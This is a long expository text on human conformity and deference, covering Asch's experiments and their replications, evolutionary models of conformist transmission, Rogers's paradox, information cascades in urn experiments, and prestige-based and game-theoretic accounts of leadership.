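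After the session, the experimenter showed some of the same lines again to students who had often given in. They all judged the lines correctly, so the group had not damaged their ability to see the difference. But Asch did not report how many students fell into each of the three groups, so the share of wrong answers that were knowingly false is unknown. The interviews are also imperfect evidence. When 58 students were asked how often they had gone against their own first choice, nearly all who had done so gave too low a number, and Asch suspected that most of them did not want to admit it. Some of their reasons for giving in, such as not wanting to spoil the experimenter's results, could have been excuses.

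Some of the independent students also gave answers that didn't match their private beliefs. They were convinced that the majority was right, but they still called out what they saw because the experimenter had asked them to. An observer who heard only their answers would have thought they were confident.

### Other countries, and a franc for each correct answer

Critics have suggested that Asch's results depended on their time and place. He worked during the McCarthy era, when Americans could lose their jobs over suspected communist sympathies, and two British psychologists who failed to repeat his findings in about 1980 called the study a "child of its time". Bond and Smith combined 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the group on 29% of critical trials, with results ranging from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used Asch's exact lines and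 live confederates averaged 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s but had not disappeared, so the critics were partly right.

Bond and Smith also found more conformity in countries where people put the group's goals ahead of their own. That result is somewhat uncertain, because 97 of the experiments were American and ten countries contributed only one each. Similar differences appear between small societies. The psychologist John Berry found that the Temne of Sierra Leone, who farm, conformed more than the Inuit of Baffin Island, who hunt and fish. He argued that farming peoples raise their children to be obedient, while hunters need theirs to be self-reliant. The contrast between Ngandu and Aka children fits his theory, but his later studies supported it less strongly.

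Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates, ten sets of lines and six critical trials. They paid everyone 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and gave a randomly chosen half of the students one more franc for each correct answer. The 99 students without the bonus gave wrong answers on 33% of critical trials, close to Asch's figure. The 103 with the bonus did so on 25%.

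The drop helps explain why people give in. The chance to earn a franc gives people a reason to abandon the group's answer only if they think it is wrong, so at least some of the unpaid students were probably saying things they did not believe. An earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, fits this explanation. The promise of a reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard and the others' answers might have been useful. It is less clear why some of the Bern students gave in despite the bonus. They may have trusted the group, or they may have preferred losing a franc to looking foolish.

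Other recent replications also found the effect. According to Franzen and Mader, 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina gave wrong answers 35% of the time, and 40 male students in Japan did so 25% of the time.

The Bern students also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates all say yes or all say no. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. That figure isn't comparable with the 33% for lines, because it is the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions. Nobody asked the students again in private, so the gap may partly reflect students who agreed out of politeness without changing their minds. Franzen and Mader point out that the questions were mild and that many students may never have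 thought about them before, which would have made it easier to go along with the group.

### Keeping one's place in the group

People may deny what they see in order to agree with strangers because humans evolved to find open disagreement unpleasant. On this evolutionary explanation, people who kept the goodwill of their group did better than those who lost it. Groups do often ridicule, punish or reject members who deviate. On this view, giving in about the length of a line is a small sacrifice for belonging, which was once necessary for survival. This is compatible with Simon's model, in which part of the benefit of docility comes from other people's support.

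In *Going Along Versus Going Alone*, Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues (2006) used evolutionary reasoning to predict when people would conform. Many animals crowd together when a predator is near, so people who feel threatened should conform more. The researchers also argued that women tend to prefer men who seem assertive and independent, while men tend to value agreeableness in women. Thoughts of romance should therefore make men disagree with a group and women agree with it.

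In their first experiment, 237 students privately rated 40 images. Some then read a story about being alone in a house at night as an intruder came closer, some read about a romantic day on holiday, and the rest read a neutral story or none. Afterwards they rated one of the images again in an online chat room, after three supposed group members of their own sex had all praised it or all dismissed it. The threatening story increased conformity in both sexes, but accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The romantic story made men disagree with the group when the group disliked the image, but not when the group liked it. The researchers had predicted this because they thought a man who contradicts praise looks independent but also sour. Women conformed somewhat more when the group was positive, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

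The other two experiments dealt only with romance. In the second, 69 students saw how earlier participants had supposedly answered a survey. On matters of taste, such as choosing between a Mercedes and a BMW, the romantic story made men conform less and women more. On questions with a right answer, such as which of two airlines is more punctual, it made both men and women conform more, presumably because being proved wrong would not impress anyone. In the third, with 215 students, men again went against a small group on matters of taste, but only when the group was unanimous. The increase in women's conformity was not significant.

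These results are more specific than we would expect from a general tendency to imitate, which counts in the theory's favour. Men who had simply been taught to look tough should have resisted the group after reading about an intruder, but the men did the opposite. However, people could also learn from experience when disagreeing makes a good impression, and the experiments can't show whether this sense is learned or evolved. The finding about threat matters most for the idea that conformity keeps people safe, but it comes from a single experiment with a small effect, and the threat was an intruder rather than being thrown out of a group.

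If agreement protects a person's place in the group, people should give in more to friends than to strangers they will never meet again. At one of the three colleges where Asch ran the line experiments, the confederates were often friends or acquaintances of the student they were misleading. Students there made errors on 33.4% of critical trials, slightly fewer than at the other two colleges. Bond and Smith likewise found little difference between friends and strangers in American studies, though people conformed less to a group they saw as outsiders. One Japanese study did find much more conformity among friends. A defender of the evolutionary reading could reply that our ancestors rarely met people they would never see again, so the disposition to conform does not distinguish friends from strangers. Yielding to a room of strangers would then be a mismatch between that disposition and modern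 life. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because either result would fit it.

### What a wrong answer reveals

Many people have taken Asch's results as proof that most of us are weak-minded. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) describes a widespread Western view that standing up to a group takes courage and strength. Asch partly shared this view, and was troubled that intelligent, well-meaning young people were "willing to call white black". But he warned readers of his Scientific American article not to underestimate people's capacity for independence. Nearly all his participants, including those who gave in, told him that independence was better than conformity.

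Giving in to a group does not appear to be a sign of a weak mind. Franzen and Mader found no clear association between conformity and intelligence, self-esteem or the need for approval. Of the five broad personality traits they also measured, only openness to experience had a clear association, with more open people giving in less. Their tests were short and could have missed weaker links, but a strong one should have shown up.

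Suppose an observer wants to use a student's answers to judge whether the student has poor eyesight. Assume that one student in 100 does, and that these students misjudge half of the lines. Those two figures are invented, but the error rates for students with good eyesight come from Asch's experiments. Students with good eyesight make a mistake 0.7% of the time when judging alone, so a wrong answer given alone is about 71 times as likely from a student with poor eyesight, and it raises the chance of poor eyesight from 1% to about 42%. Students with good eyesight give a wrong answer 36.8% of the time when facing the group. A wrong answer is then only about 1.4 times as likely from a student with poor eyesight, so the chance of poor eyesight hardly changes.

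The same goes for faults of character. If Asch's students count as sound, one wrong answer on a critical trial can have a ratio of at most 2.7, even if every faulty person would have given in. Giving in on all 12 trials could be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to about 20, since only 6 of the 123 students did it. But an observer can't calculate that ratio by multiplying 12 separate ones, because the trials were not independent. Most students who gave in often during the first half of the session also did so in the second half. Asch could not tell whether this reflected a lasting trait or whether students had committed themselves to a course early in the session.

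The fault, if there was one, depends on why the student gave in. A student who decided that eight people were more likely to be right than he was reasoned sensibly, since eight people who agree about something so obvious are nearly always correct. He was fooled by an organised lie, so McKay and Dennett's leniency towards people deceived by liars applies to him. A student who knowingly gave a false answer had nothing wrong with his beliefs, but he failed to report them honestly when asked to. This harmed nobody, and all he gained was relief from a few awkward seconds.

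The damage can be much greater for a group that relies on such reports. A chairman who goes round a table and hears eight people agree may take the ninth person's agreement as strong confirmation because he assumes it is independent. When Asch's confederates were right, students agreed with them on 735 of 738 occasions. When the confederates were wrong, students repeated their exact answer on 492 of 1,476 occasions, or one-third. A student's agreement was therefore only about three times as likely when the group was right as when it was wrong, so it would give the chairman very little confirmation. If the students had written their answers down before anyone spoke, they would have matched a wrong answer at most 0.7% of the time, and the ratio would have been about 140.

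Disagreement, by contrast, is highly informative. Students contradicted the confederates with the correct answer 63% of the time when the confederates were wrong, but disagreed with them only 0.4% of the time when the confederates were right. On questions this easy, a lone dissenter deserves far more attention than a ninth person who agrees. A dissenter also makes it easier for later speakers to be honest, even if his own answer is wrong.

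Many of Asch's students protected themselves by choosing a line before the first person spoke and then sticking to it. Asch had the impression that this made them considerably more independent, though he had no measurements of the effect. A committee can get the same protection by collecting written answers before the discussion starts.

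## The majority in evolutionary models and in urn experiments

Asch told the majorities in his experiments to give wrong answers. Most majorities have not been told to do this, and people who follow them often do better than people who rely on themselves. Biologists and economists have worked out when following the majority works better, and how a group can go wrong even though each member has good reason to follow the others.

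### Copying a behaviour more than its share

Suppose 60% of the farmers in a valley store grain in jars and the rest use pits. A young farmer who copies one neighbour at random has a 60% chance of using jars. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that social psychologists would probably call this conformity, since she is likely to end up with the majority. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built some of the first mathematical models of cultural evolution, use a stricter definition. In what they call conformist transmission, her chance of adopting the most common behaviour is greater than that behaviour's share, which here means above 60%.

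In their standard rule, she looks at three people. If all three use jars, so does she. If two of them do, her chance of using jars is 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, it is 1/3 − D/3. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* sets out these chances in full. D, which is between 0 and 1, is the strength of her conformist bias. At 0 she in effect copies one of the three at random, and at 1 she always sides with the majority.

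If a share p of the valley uses jars, the chance that all three of her neighbours do is p³. The chance is 3p²(1 − p) for exactly two and 3p(1 − p)² for exactly one. Multiplying each by her chance of then choosing jars, and adding, gives

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D at 1, a behaviour that 60% of people share rises to 64.8% in the next generation, and one at 40% falls to 35.2%. These shifts accumulate, and after five generations 97% of the valley uses jars. The formula has no term for how well each method keeps grain dry, so the valley abandons pits just as fast even if they are better.

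One limit of the rule is that it never produces a sharp switch at 50%, because someone who sees only three people can't reliably tell which behaviour is in the majority. *Conformity in mate choice* reports that some real learners do respond that sharply.

### When selection favours it

Siding with the majority is worthwhile if the better behaviour is usually the more common one. If 60% of people have the better behaviour, a random copier acquires it 60% of the time and a full conformist 64.8% of the time. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) used simulations to test whether that advantage lasts when the better behaviour keeps changing.

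Their simulated individuals choose between two behaviours, one of which improves their chances of survival. The better behaviour can change from one generation to the next. Individuals act on their own evidence if it is clear, and otherwise copy by Boyd and Richerson's rule. Some then migrate, bringing behaviours that may not suit their new home. Genes determine how clear the evidence has to be and how strong the conformist bias is. Each simulation starts with a population in which almost no one ever copies, and runs for 300,000 generations.

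A strong conformist bias evolved in most of the 152 simulations. In one series, individuals who relied only on their own evidence would have been right 84% of the time, and 2% of each population migrated per generation. Individuals came to copy 67% of the time when the environment stayed the same in 98 generations out of 100, but only 20% of the time when it stayed the same in 70. D, the strength of the conformist bias, remained above 0.8 in both cases. The rate of environmental change therefore strongly affected how often individuals copied, but when they did copy, they did best by siding with the majority.

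The bias was weaker when the environment changed almost at random, or when individual evidence was so poor that the majority was barely more reliable than a single individual. It was also weaker without migration, because nearly everyone already behaved correctly, so copying a random neighbour worked as well as copying the majority.

John Tooby had objected that conformists would keep their old habits after a sudden change, since the new behaviour would at first be rare. In the simulation, individuals with clear evidence switch on their own, and once enough of them have switched, the majority rule helps the new behaviour spread. *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning* modelled learners who combine their own evidence with other people's behaviour by Bayes' theorem, and also concluded that a conformist bias should be universal.

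Henrich and Boyd assume that one behaviour is best for everyone in a given place. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, consider learners who may differ from the people they watch. If a learner does differ, the behaviour that suits her is likely to be rare among the others, so conformity harms her. For example, an employee with a nut allergy could get ill from ordering the same lunch as the rest of the office.

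Good inventions are also rare at first, and some theorists have concluded that selection should work against conformity because conformity stops improvements from building up. Henrich and Boyd give the possible example of coastal peoples in New Guinea, who have probably seen feathered arrows for centuries but have not adopted them, although such arrows are plainly better for hunting.

### Rogers's paradox

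Copying can spread through a population without making it any better off. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species called snerdwumps. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, at some loss of fitness, while the others copy a random member of the previous generation.

The right behaviour adds b to a snerdwump's baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Working it out costs bc, so a learner's fitness is w + b(1 − c) whatever the others do. Now suppose a share x of the population copies. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment is thrown into confusion, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. Every copied behaviour began with a learner, who worked it out one generation ago with probability 1 − x, two generations ago with probability x(1 − x), and so on. It is worth b if the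 environment has been stable since then, and nothing on average if not. If copying is free, adding up the series gives a copier a fitness of

w + b(1 − x)(1 − u)/(1 − x(1 − u))

In the table, w and b are both 1, c is 0.5 and u is 0.1. These values are invented.

| Share who copy | Fitness of a learner | Fitness of a copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
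| 50% | 1.5 | 1.82 | 1.66 |
| 89% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

While copiers are rare, they get fresh information without doing the work of learning it themselves. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers and the information goes stale. The population would be better off if copying stopped spreading at 50%, but at that point a copier still does better than a learner, so selection pushes the share up to 89%. Everyone then averages 1.5, the same as if nobody had copied. This effect is absent from Simon's model of docility because the benefit of learning from others there stays the same however many people rely on it.

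Most people would agree that culture has made humans better off, so the snerdwumps must lack something. *Model 19*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, describes "critical learners", who copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour is wrong. They outcompete both pure copiers and pure learners. With the values in the table, a population of critical learners would have an average fitness of 1.975, provided that checking whether a behaviour worked didn't lower their fitness. Learning for themselves would lower it only when the right behaviour had changed, which happens in 5% of generations. This works only if failures are noticeable, and an illegal office procedure may run smoothly for ten years before anyone notices a problem.

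### Vervet monkeys and S-shaped curves

In 2013 Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten reported apparent conformity in wild vervet monkeys. They gave each group maize in two colours and made one colour taste bitter, so the monkeys learned to eat only the other. After the researchers stopped adding the bitter taste, infants still ate the colour their mothers ate. Most males who moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to the local colour, although their own experience had taught them to avoid it.

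Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, object that this does not show conformist transmission. If 95% of a group eats pink maize, a male who copies one monkey at random will eat pink 95% of the time. Under Boyd and Richerson's rule with D at 1, he will eat pink 99% of the time. Telling those figures apart would take many dozens of migrating males, and van de Waal's team had only a few. Switching may have been sensible whichever rule the males used, since the residents probably knew more about the local food.

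Researchers usually look for conformist transmission by plotting how likely individuals are to adopt a behaviour against how common it is. Random copying produces a straight line, and a conformist bias produces an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Acerbi and colleagues simulated populations under ten different rules and found that two rules with no conformist bias also produced results that fitted an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. In one, everyone copied at random from the same five individuals. The behaviour of a group of five is more likely to be lopsided than that of a group of a hundred, so copying them exaggerates whatever majority there is. In the other, everyone preferred one of the behaviours.

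*Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (2018) takes the opposite view. The problem is less serious in laboratory experiments, where researchers know exactly which choices each participant saw, and Acerbi and colleagues accept that some of these experiments show the bias. They doubt that it matters much in ordinary life, because in the laboratory a participant sees everyone's choices on a screen without any effort, which encourages her to use them.

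### How people respond to a majority

In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) tested 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. In one of their four experiments, 57 participants judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. They then saw what up to twelve others had supposedly answered, and could change their own answer. Their response was S-shaped only when they saw many others' answers and were unsure of their own. Even then, they gave the majority extra weight only when it was well above half.

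Relying on others when unsure was a good policy, because participants with little confidence were wrong more often. Across the experiments, people also used others' choices more when the task was hard, when finding out for themselves was expensive, and when the person they could copy had done well. But they generally favoured their own information. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this explains Asch's results too. Even someone who copied a random member of the group would always have followed the unanimous majorities in his experiments, but his students usually didn't, probably because the lines were so easy to judge.

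Most of these experiments offer only two options, which may hide some of the bias. If half the people in a town wear black shirts and the shops sell only black and white, black is no more popular than chance would make it. If the shops sell four colours, 50% is twice what chance would produce. In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) asked 74 people, mostly students, to look at two to six lines for three seconds and pick the longest. The participants then saw one another's real choices and answered again, for money.

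| Number of lines | Share of others choosing a line before a participant was 50% likely to choose it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 35% |

Participants changed about 10% of their answers when choosing between two lines and nearly 30% when choosing among six. If 80% of the others chose one line, a participant's estimated chance of choosing it too was 59% with two lines and over 99% with six.

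Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that 97% of participants in this experiment had a conformist bias. But they measured how steeply a participant's chance of choosing a line rises with the share of others who chose it, and a steep rise may start only when the majority is already large. With two lines, their fitted curve gives a participant only a 26% chance of choosing a line that 60% of the others chose, while someone copying a random person would have a 60% chance. The 26% is probably somewhat too low, because the calculation leaves out people who picked the same line both times.

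People with higher IQ scores changed their answers slightly less often. But the conformist bias was strongest at both ends of the IQ scale, and Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that the cleverest participants used it strategically. If so, a strong response to majorities is a poor indicator of whether someone reasons badly.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for a conformist bias is weaker. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to write or draw answers to questions on cards, and varied how many of the cards already on display had writing. The displayed cards influenced visitors, but no more than in proportion to how many had writing or drawings. Popes may have been more conformist in choosing their names. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026) compared the sequence of papal names with simulated ones,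 and found that in most 200-year periods the choices fitted a preference for common names and ruled out a preference for rare ones, while in some periods the reverse was true. Acerbi's objection applies to this evidence, since popes who all admired the same few predecessors could produce much the same pattern.

### A crowd that is close enough to the truth

Suppose a person estimates the chance that a firm will do well. Her estimates are right on average but scatter around the truth by 20 percentage points, so her average squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If she moves halfway towards the crowd's estimate, her scatter falls to 10 points, which contributes 0.01 to the error, but she also takes on half of the crowd's error. If the crowd is off by 10 points, her average squared error is 0.01 + 0.05² = 0.0125. If it is off by 40 points, her average squared error is 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05, and she would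 have done better alone. Moving halfway helps her only if the crowd is off by less than about 35 points.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) proves more generally that conforming always reduces the scatter in a person's beliefs, so it helps whenever the crowd is at least as close to the truth as the person's own average estimate. If the crowd is further away, conforming helps only those whose own beliefs are scattered enough.

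They then simulate a market of 500 investors who interpret news in five different ways. The conformists look at the average belief to decide how far to trust each piece of news, so they still use their own information and don't copy anyone's belief. Every ten rounds, the investors with the largest errors are the most likely to drop out, and random newcomers replace them. Conformists end up as the largest group at all five levels of uncertainty, with 38 to 43% of the market.

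This result makes conformity look better than it is in one respect. The firm's outcome is redrawn each round, but the investors combine their news as if it were all about one fixed outcome. An investor who weighs every item correctly therefore becomes certain that a firm with a 70% chance of success will succeed. Conforming protects investors from this mistake. When the outcome really is certain, investors who don't conform get closer to the truth.

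The average belief stays accurate largely because investors with bad beliefs keep leaving. Many groups have no such process. Nobody in the office loses their job for believing that backdated invoices are legal, so a newcomer there has less reason to expect the consensus to be right.

### Information cascades

In the economists' models, people can stop using their own information entirely, even though they reason perfectly. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in 1997 with two urns of three balls each. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each participant heard the earlier guesses but did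 not see the earlier draws.

Suppose the first person draws *a* and says "A". If the second also draws *a*, she says "A" too. If she draws *b*, the evidence is tied, and we can assume she goes by her own draw and says "B". In either case, everyone listening can work out what both people drew.

If the first two people both say "A", a third person who draws *b* knows of two draws for A and one for B. The odds are two to one in favour of A, so she should say "A" despite her own draw. She would also have said "A" after drawing *a*, so the fourth person learns nothing from her guess. The fourth person is then in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that, which is called an information cascade. If the first two people disagree, their draws cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

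The chance that a cascade is wrong follows from the first pair. Both draws are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and they differ with probability 4/9. If they differ, the process starts again with the next pair. Writing x for the chance of ending in a wrong cascade,

x = 1/9 + (4/9)x

so x = 1/5. After ten people, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun.

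A person who goes by her own draw is wrong one time in three, and someone who follows a cascade is wrong one time in five, so a person does better by following. But suppose 101 people wrote down their draws and took a majority vote. The vote would be wrong only if at least 51 draws were wrong. The chance of exactly k wrong draws is C(101, k)(1/3)ᵏ(2/3)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of 101. Adding this up from k = 51 to 101 gives about 0.00027, or one time in 3,700.

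Even seven people who vote this way are wrong only 17% of the time, which is less often than a cascade of any length. A cascade begins after an average of only 3.6 people have drawn, and every later draw goes unused.

Cascades formed in Anderson and Holt's laboratory, and some were wrong even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Someone who controlled the first two speakers could mislead everybody else. Suppose followers can't tell which sequences a cheat has rigged, and rigged sequences always end in the wrong answer. If a share e of sequences is rigged, followers are wrong with probability 1/5 + 4e/5. They still do better than people who rely only on their own draws as long as e is below 1/6.

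### Following too little

Real participants follow others less than they should by this reasoning. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many cascade experiments and found that people often stuck to their own signal when the earlier guesses were better evidence and following them would have earned more money.

When the third person hears "A" twice and draws *b*, she halves her chance of being right, from two-thirds to one-third, if she doesn't follow the others. Some people may not follow because they doubt that the earlier guessers reasoned properly. Others may prefer to work things out for themselves, and several of Morgan's participants said they enjoyed trying.

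But her mistake helps the people who come after her, because if she says "B", they learn what she drew. If all 101 people announced their own draws, each would be wrong a third of the time, but anyone who counted the announcements would almost never be wrong. So the stubborn person is worse at using evidence than her neighbours but more useful to the group. An organisation that dismissed everyone who failed to follow good evidence would lose much of its information.

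### Finding the fault in a group

Each follower in a wrong cascade has weighed the evidence correctly, so an observer who examines them one at a time will find no fault. The hundredth person would have agreed just as readily in a right cascade, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence of whether the cascade is right or wrong.

The observer can learn more by asking how many people judged independently. Morgan and colleagues prove that a stronger consensus is more likely to be right, but only if people decide independently and are right more often than chance. In the office, the observer would ask each clerk how they learned that backdating is allowed. If ten clerks all learned it from the same predecessor, their agreement is no more evidence than one person's opinion.

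Hidden dissent reveals even more about whether a cascade is wrong. About a third of the followers in a right cascade have drawn a ball that contradicts what they say, compared with about two-thirds in a wrong one. Suppose the observer asks ten followers in private what they drew, and seven report a draw against the group. Each of those seven doubles the odds that the cascade is wrong, and each of the other three halves them, so together the ten answers multiply the odds by 2⁴, or 16. The odds began at 1 to 4 and are now 16 to 4, which makes the cascade 80% likely to be wrong, although all ten followers agreed with it in public. The observer has to ask what they drew, because if asked which urn they believe in, they would all repeat the group's answer even in private, since it is the sensible one given what they have heard.

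An organisation can also give the same problem to two groups that don't communicate. Two cascades about the same urn reach the same answer only 68% of the time, since both are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. Two groups of 101 that each pool their members' draws agree more than 99.9% of the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore a sign that the order of speaking is deciding the answers. Agreement is less reassuring, because two offices that learned their procedures from the same mistaken manual will also agree.

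## Why people follow leaders in small societies

People who follow a majority give each of its members the same weight, but people also follow particular individuals. A young hunter may copy the best archer in camp because he wants to shoot like him, or obey the strongest man because he is afraid of him. Both would look like deference to an onlooker. Evolutionary researchers have two main explanations for why people defer willingly. Either leaders are good people to learn from, or groups with a leader get more done.

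### Prestige and dominance

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of high rank. Dominance is rank taken by force or threat, while prestige is rank that others freely grant for skill or knowledge. Many animals have dominance hierarchies. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was probably unique to humans because it depends on accurate copying, but *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) cites later researchers who see signs of it in other species. In university sports teams, according to *The Big Man Mechanism* (2015), the dominance and prestige hierarchies are uncorrelated, and prestigious people tend to be kind and even-tempered.

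Henrich and Gil-White begin their explanation of prestige with the fact that skill is hard to judge. Suppose a good hunter makes a kill on 30% of his trips and an average hunter on 20% (invented figures). After ten trips each, the good hunter has made more kills only 60% of the time. They tie 18% of the time, and the average hunter is ahead 22% of the time. A boy who chooses a teacher by counting kills will often choose the worse hunter.

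Even if the boy chooses a good hunter to learn from, he can't learn much from a distance, because success depends on bow-making, tracking, aim and perhaps how well the hunter sleeps. He needs to spend time with the expert, who has little reason to put up with him for nothing. So the boy offers deference in return, by praising the expert, helping him unasked and excusing him from some duties. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection favoured people who were inclined to ingratiate themselves with experts in this way.

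Once many people defer to a skilled hunter, a newcomer can use their deference to decide whom to learn from first, without counting each hunter's kills. And because nobody can tell which of a good hunter's habits make him successful, it may be best to copy most of them, including a few that do nothing, such as wearing a lucky charm.

Jiménez and Mesoudi see a difficulty with the idea that people defer to a skilled hunter in return for his time. If the whole camp is already trying to win the best hunter's favor, one more admirer is unlikely to get much time with him.

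### When people defer to the wrong person

When a newcomer picks a hunter because others admire him, the hunter's crowd of admirers grows without giving the next newcomer any more evidence that he is good. If each newcomer, on their own, can tell which of two hunters is better two times in three, as in the urn experiment, one camp in five will settle on the worse hunter.

In a 2001 talk, *Follow My Leader*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that people who follow both the successful and the crowd usually do well, because the crowd is usually following someone with real ability. In extreme cases, he said, a leader can instead become popular "by virtue of little other than his popularity", as a film star can be famous for being famous. Humphrey thought this was perhaps rare before modern propaganda.

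People can also fake the signs of skill. Ronay (2025), in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, compares overconfident people to certain male fig wasps, whose jaws are 50% larger than expected for their size. Rivals back away from these wasps, which do badly when they have to fight. Ronay and his colleagues simulated a series of elections in which voters favoured confidence, as real American voters had in one of their studies. The candidates became steadily more confident, and the more they used confidence to make up for a lack of ability, the less often the most able candidate won. People who hunt together every week would probably be harder to fool than the simulated voters, who never punished boasting.

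Experiments have given mixed results on how readily people stop relying on prestige when they have better information. In a study that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had spent looking at each person's design. Later they could also see each person's score, but they kept relying on attention about as much as on scores, even though attention was unrelated to success. They may have got used to relying on it in the earlier rounds. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, by contrast, participants used prestige least when they could freely see how well others had done. The same researchers found that members of volunteer groups in Cornwall chose their highest scorer, not their most respected member, to complete a bonus round of a quiz for them.

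Whether prestige follows skill in small societies is also uncertain. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, his strength with a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia, one study found that good hunters were more respected but had no more influence over village disputes. Men with more schooling and better Spanish had more influence, probably because the village now needs those skills. Another Tsimane study found no link between a man's importance and his knowledge of medicinal plants, but most of the men villagers named as important held formal positions, so the researchers were measuring formal position more than prestige.

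### Prestige in one field and deference in another

Henrich and Gil-White suggested both that prestige can be limited to one field and that prestigious people have influence outside their own field. In *Trusting the experts* (2021), Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan tested this online with 397 people. In groups of about ten, participants answered 100 questions on art, geography, languages and guessing weights. They could copy another participant on any question instead of answering it themselves.

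During the first 60 questions, anyone who chose to copy saw the others' scores on that topic, and nearly always picked the top scorer. During the last 40, participants could no longer see scores, but could see how often others had been copied earlier. The researchers estimated that a typical participant, given a choice between the count for the same topic and the count for a different one, chose the same topic about 95% of the time. When the choice was between the count for a different topic and a random ID number, they estimated that a typical participant chose the count about 89% of the time. But people in that condition copied on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the other conditions.

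So people do defer somewhat to those with prestige in another field, mainly when they have no better information. This was reasonable in the quiz, because someone who was good at art was also somewhat likely to be good at geography. People's own scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic and 0.29 to 0.55 between topics. A famous actor's success may have no such link to knowledge of medicine. Brand and colleagues point out that people can misjudge how closely two fields are related, especially if they know little about either. To someone unfamiliar with science, a biologist may seem as good a source on physics as a physicist.

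Young children make similar distinctions. In experiments by Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), three- and four-year-olds preferred the objects chosen by an adult whom bystanders had watched rather than ignored, but only if the bystanders had watched her choose objects. If the bystanders had watched her choose food, the children copied her food choices instead.

### Paying a leader to organise the group

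A crew obeys its captain even when nobody on board hopes to become one, so learning can't be the only reason people follow leaders. Mark van Vugt and his colleagues use game theory to give another reason in *Leadership, Followership, and Evolution* (2008). Suppose two people want to travel together, but one prefers the northern waterhole and the other the southern one. If both insist, each travels alone. If one follows the other, she ends up at the waterhole she likes less but still has company. Following makes sense for her even if the leader knows nothing she doesn't.

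Groups also need to stop free-riding, which means sharing in what others produce without contributing. Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, worked out when it is worth giving a leader a share of the proceeds to prevent it. In their model, each person who contributes loses c and produces b, which all n members share equally. A contributor gets back only b/n from his own contribution, so if b/n is less than c, he does better by not contributing. With c at 1, b at 2 and ten members, he gives up 1 and gets back 0.2. Each member would be 1 better off if everyone contributed, but because each does better by not contributing, nobody does and the group produces nothing.

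The members could watch and punish one another, but each would prefer to leave that work to the rest. A leader can do it for them. He spends c(m) on watching each member and keeps a share t of what the group produces. Once everyone contributes, the gains in each round are:

- each follower: (1 − t)b − c
- the leader: n(tb − c(m))

Without a leader everyone gets 0, so followers gain if t is less than 1 − c/b, and the leader gains if t is more than c(m)/b. If watching each member lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05, any t between 2.5% and 50% benefits both the leader and the followers. The table shows the gains for a leader and ten followers.

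| Leader's share | Gain for each follower | Gain for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 6.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.5 |
| 60% | −0.20 | 11.5 |

If the leader takes a 6.8% share, everyone gains equally. Hooper and colleagues expect the share to settle there if several people are equally able to lead and the group can pick whoever asks for least. If the leader takes 30%, followers still gain, but the leader gets most of the benefit.

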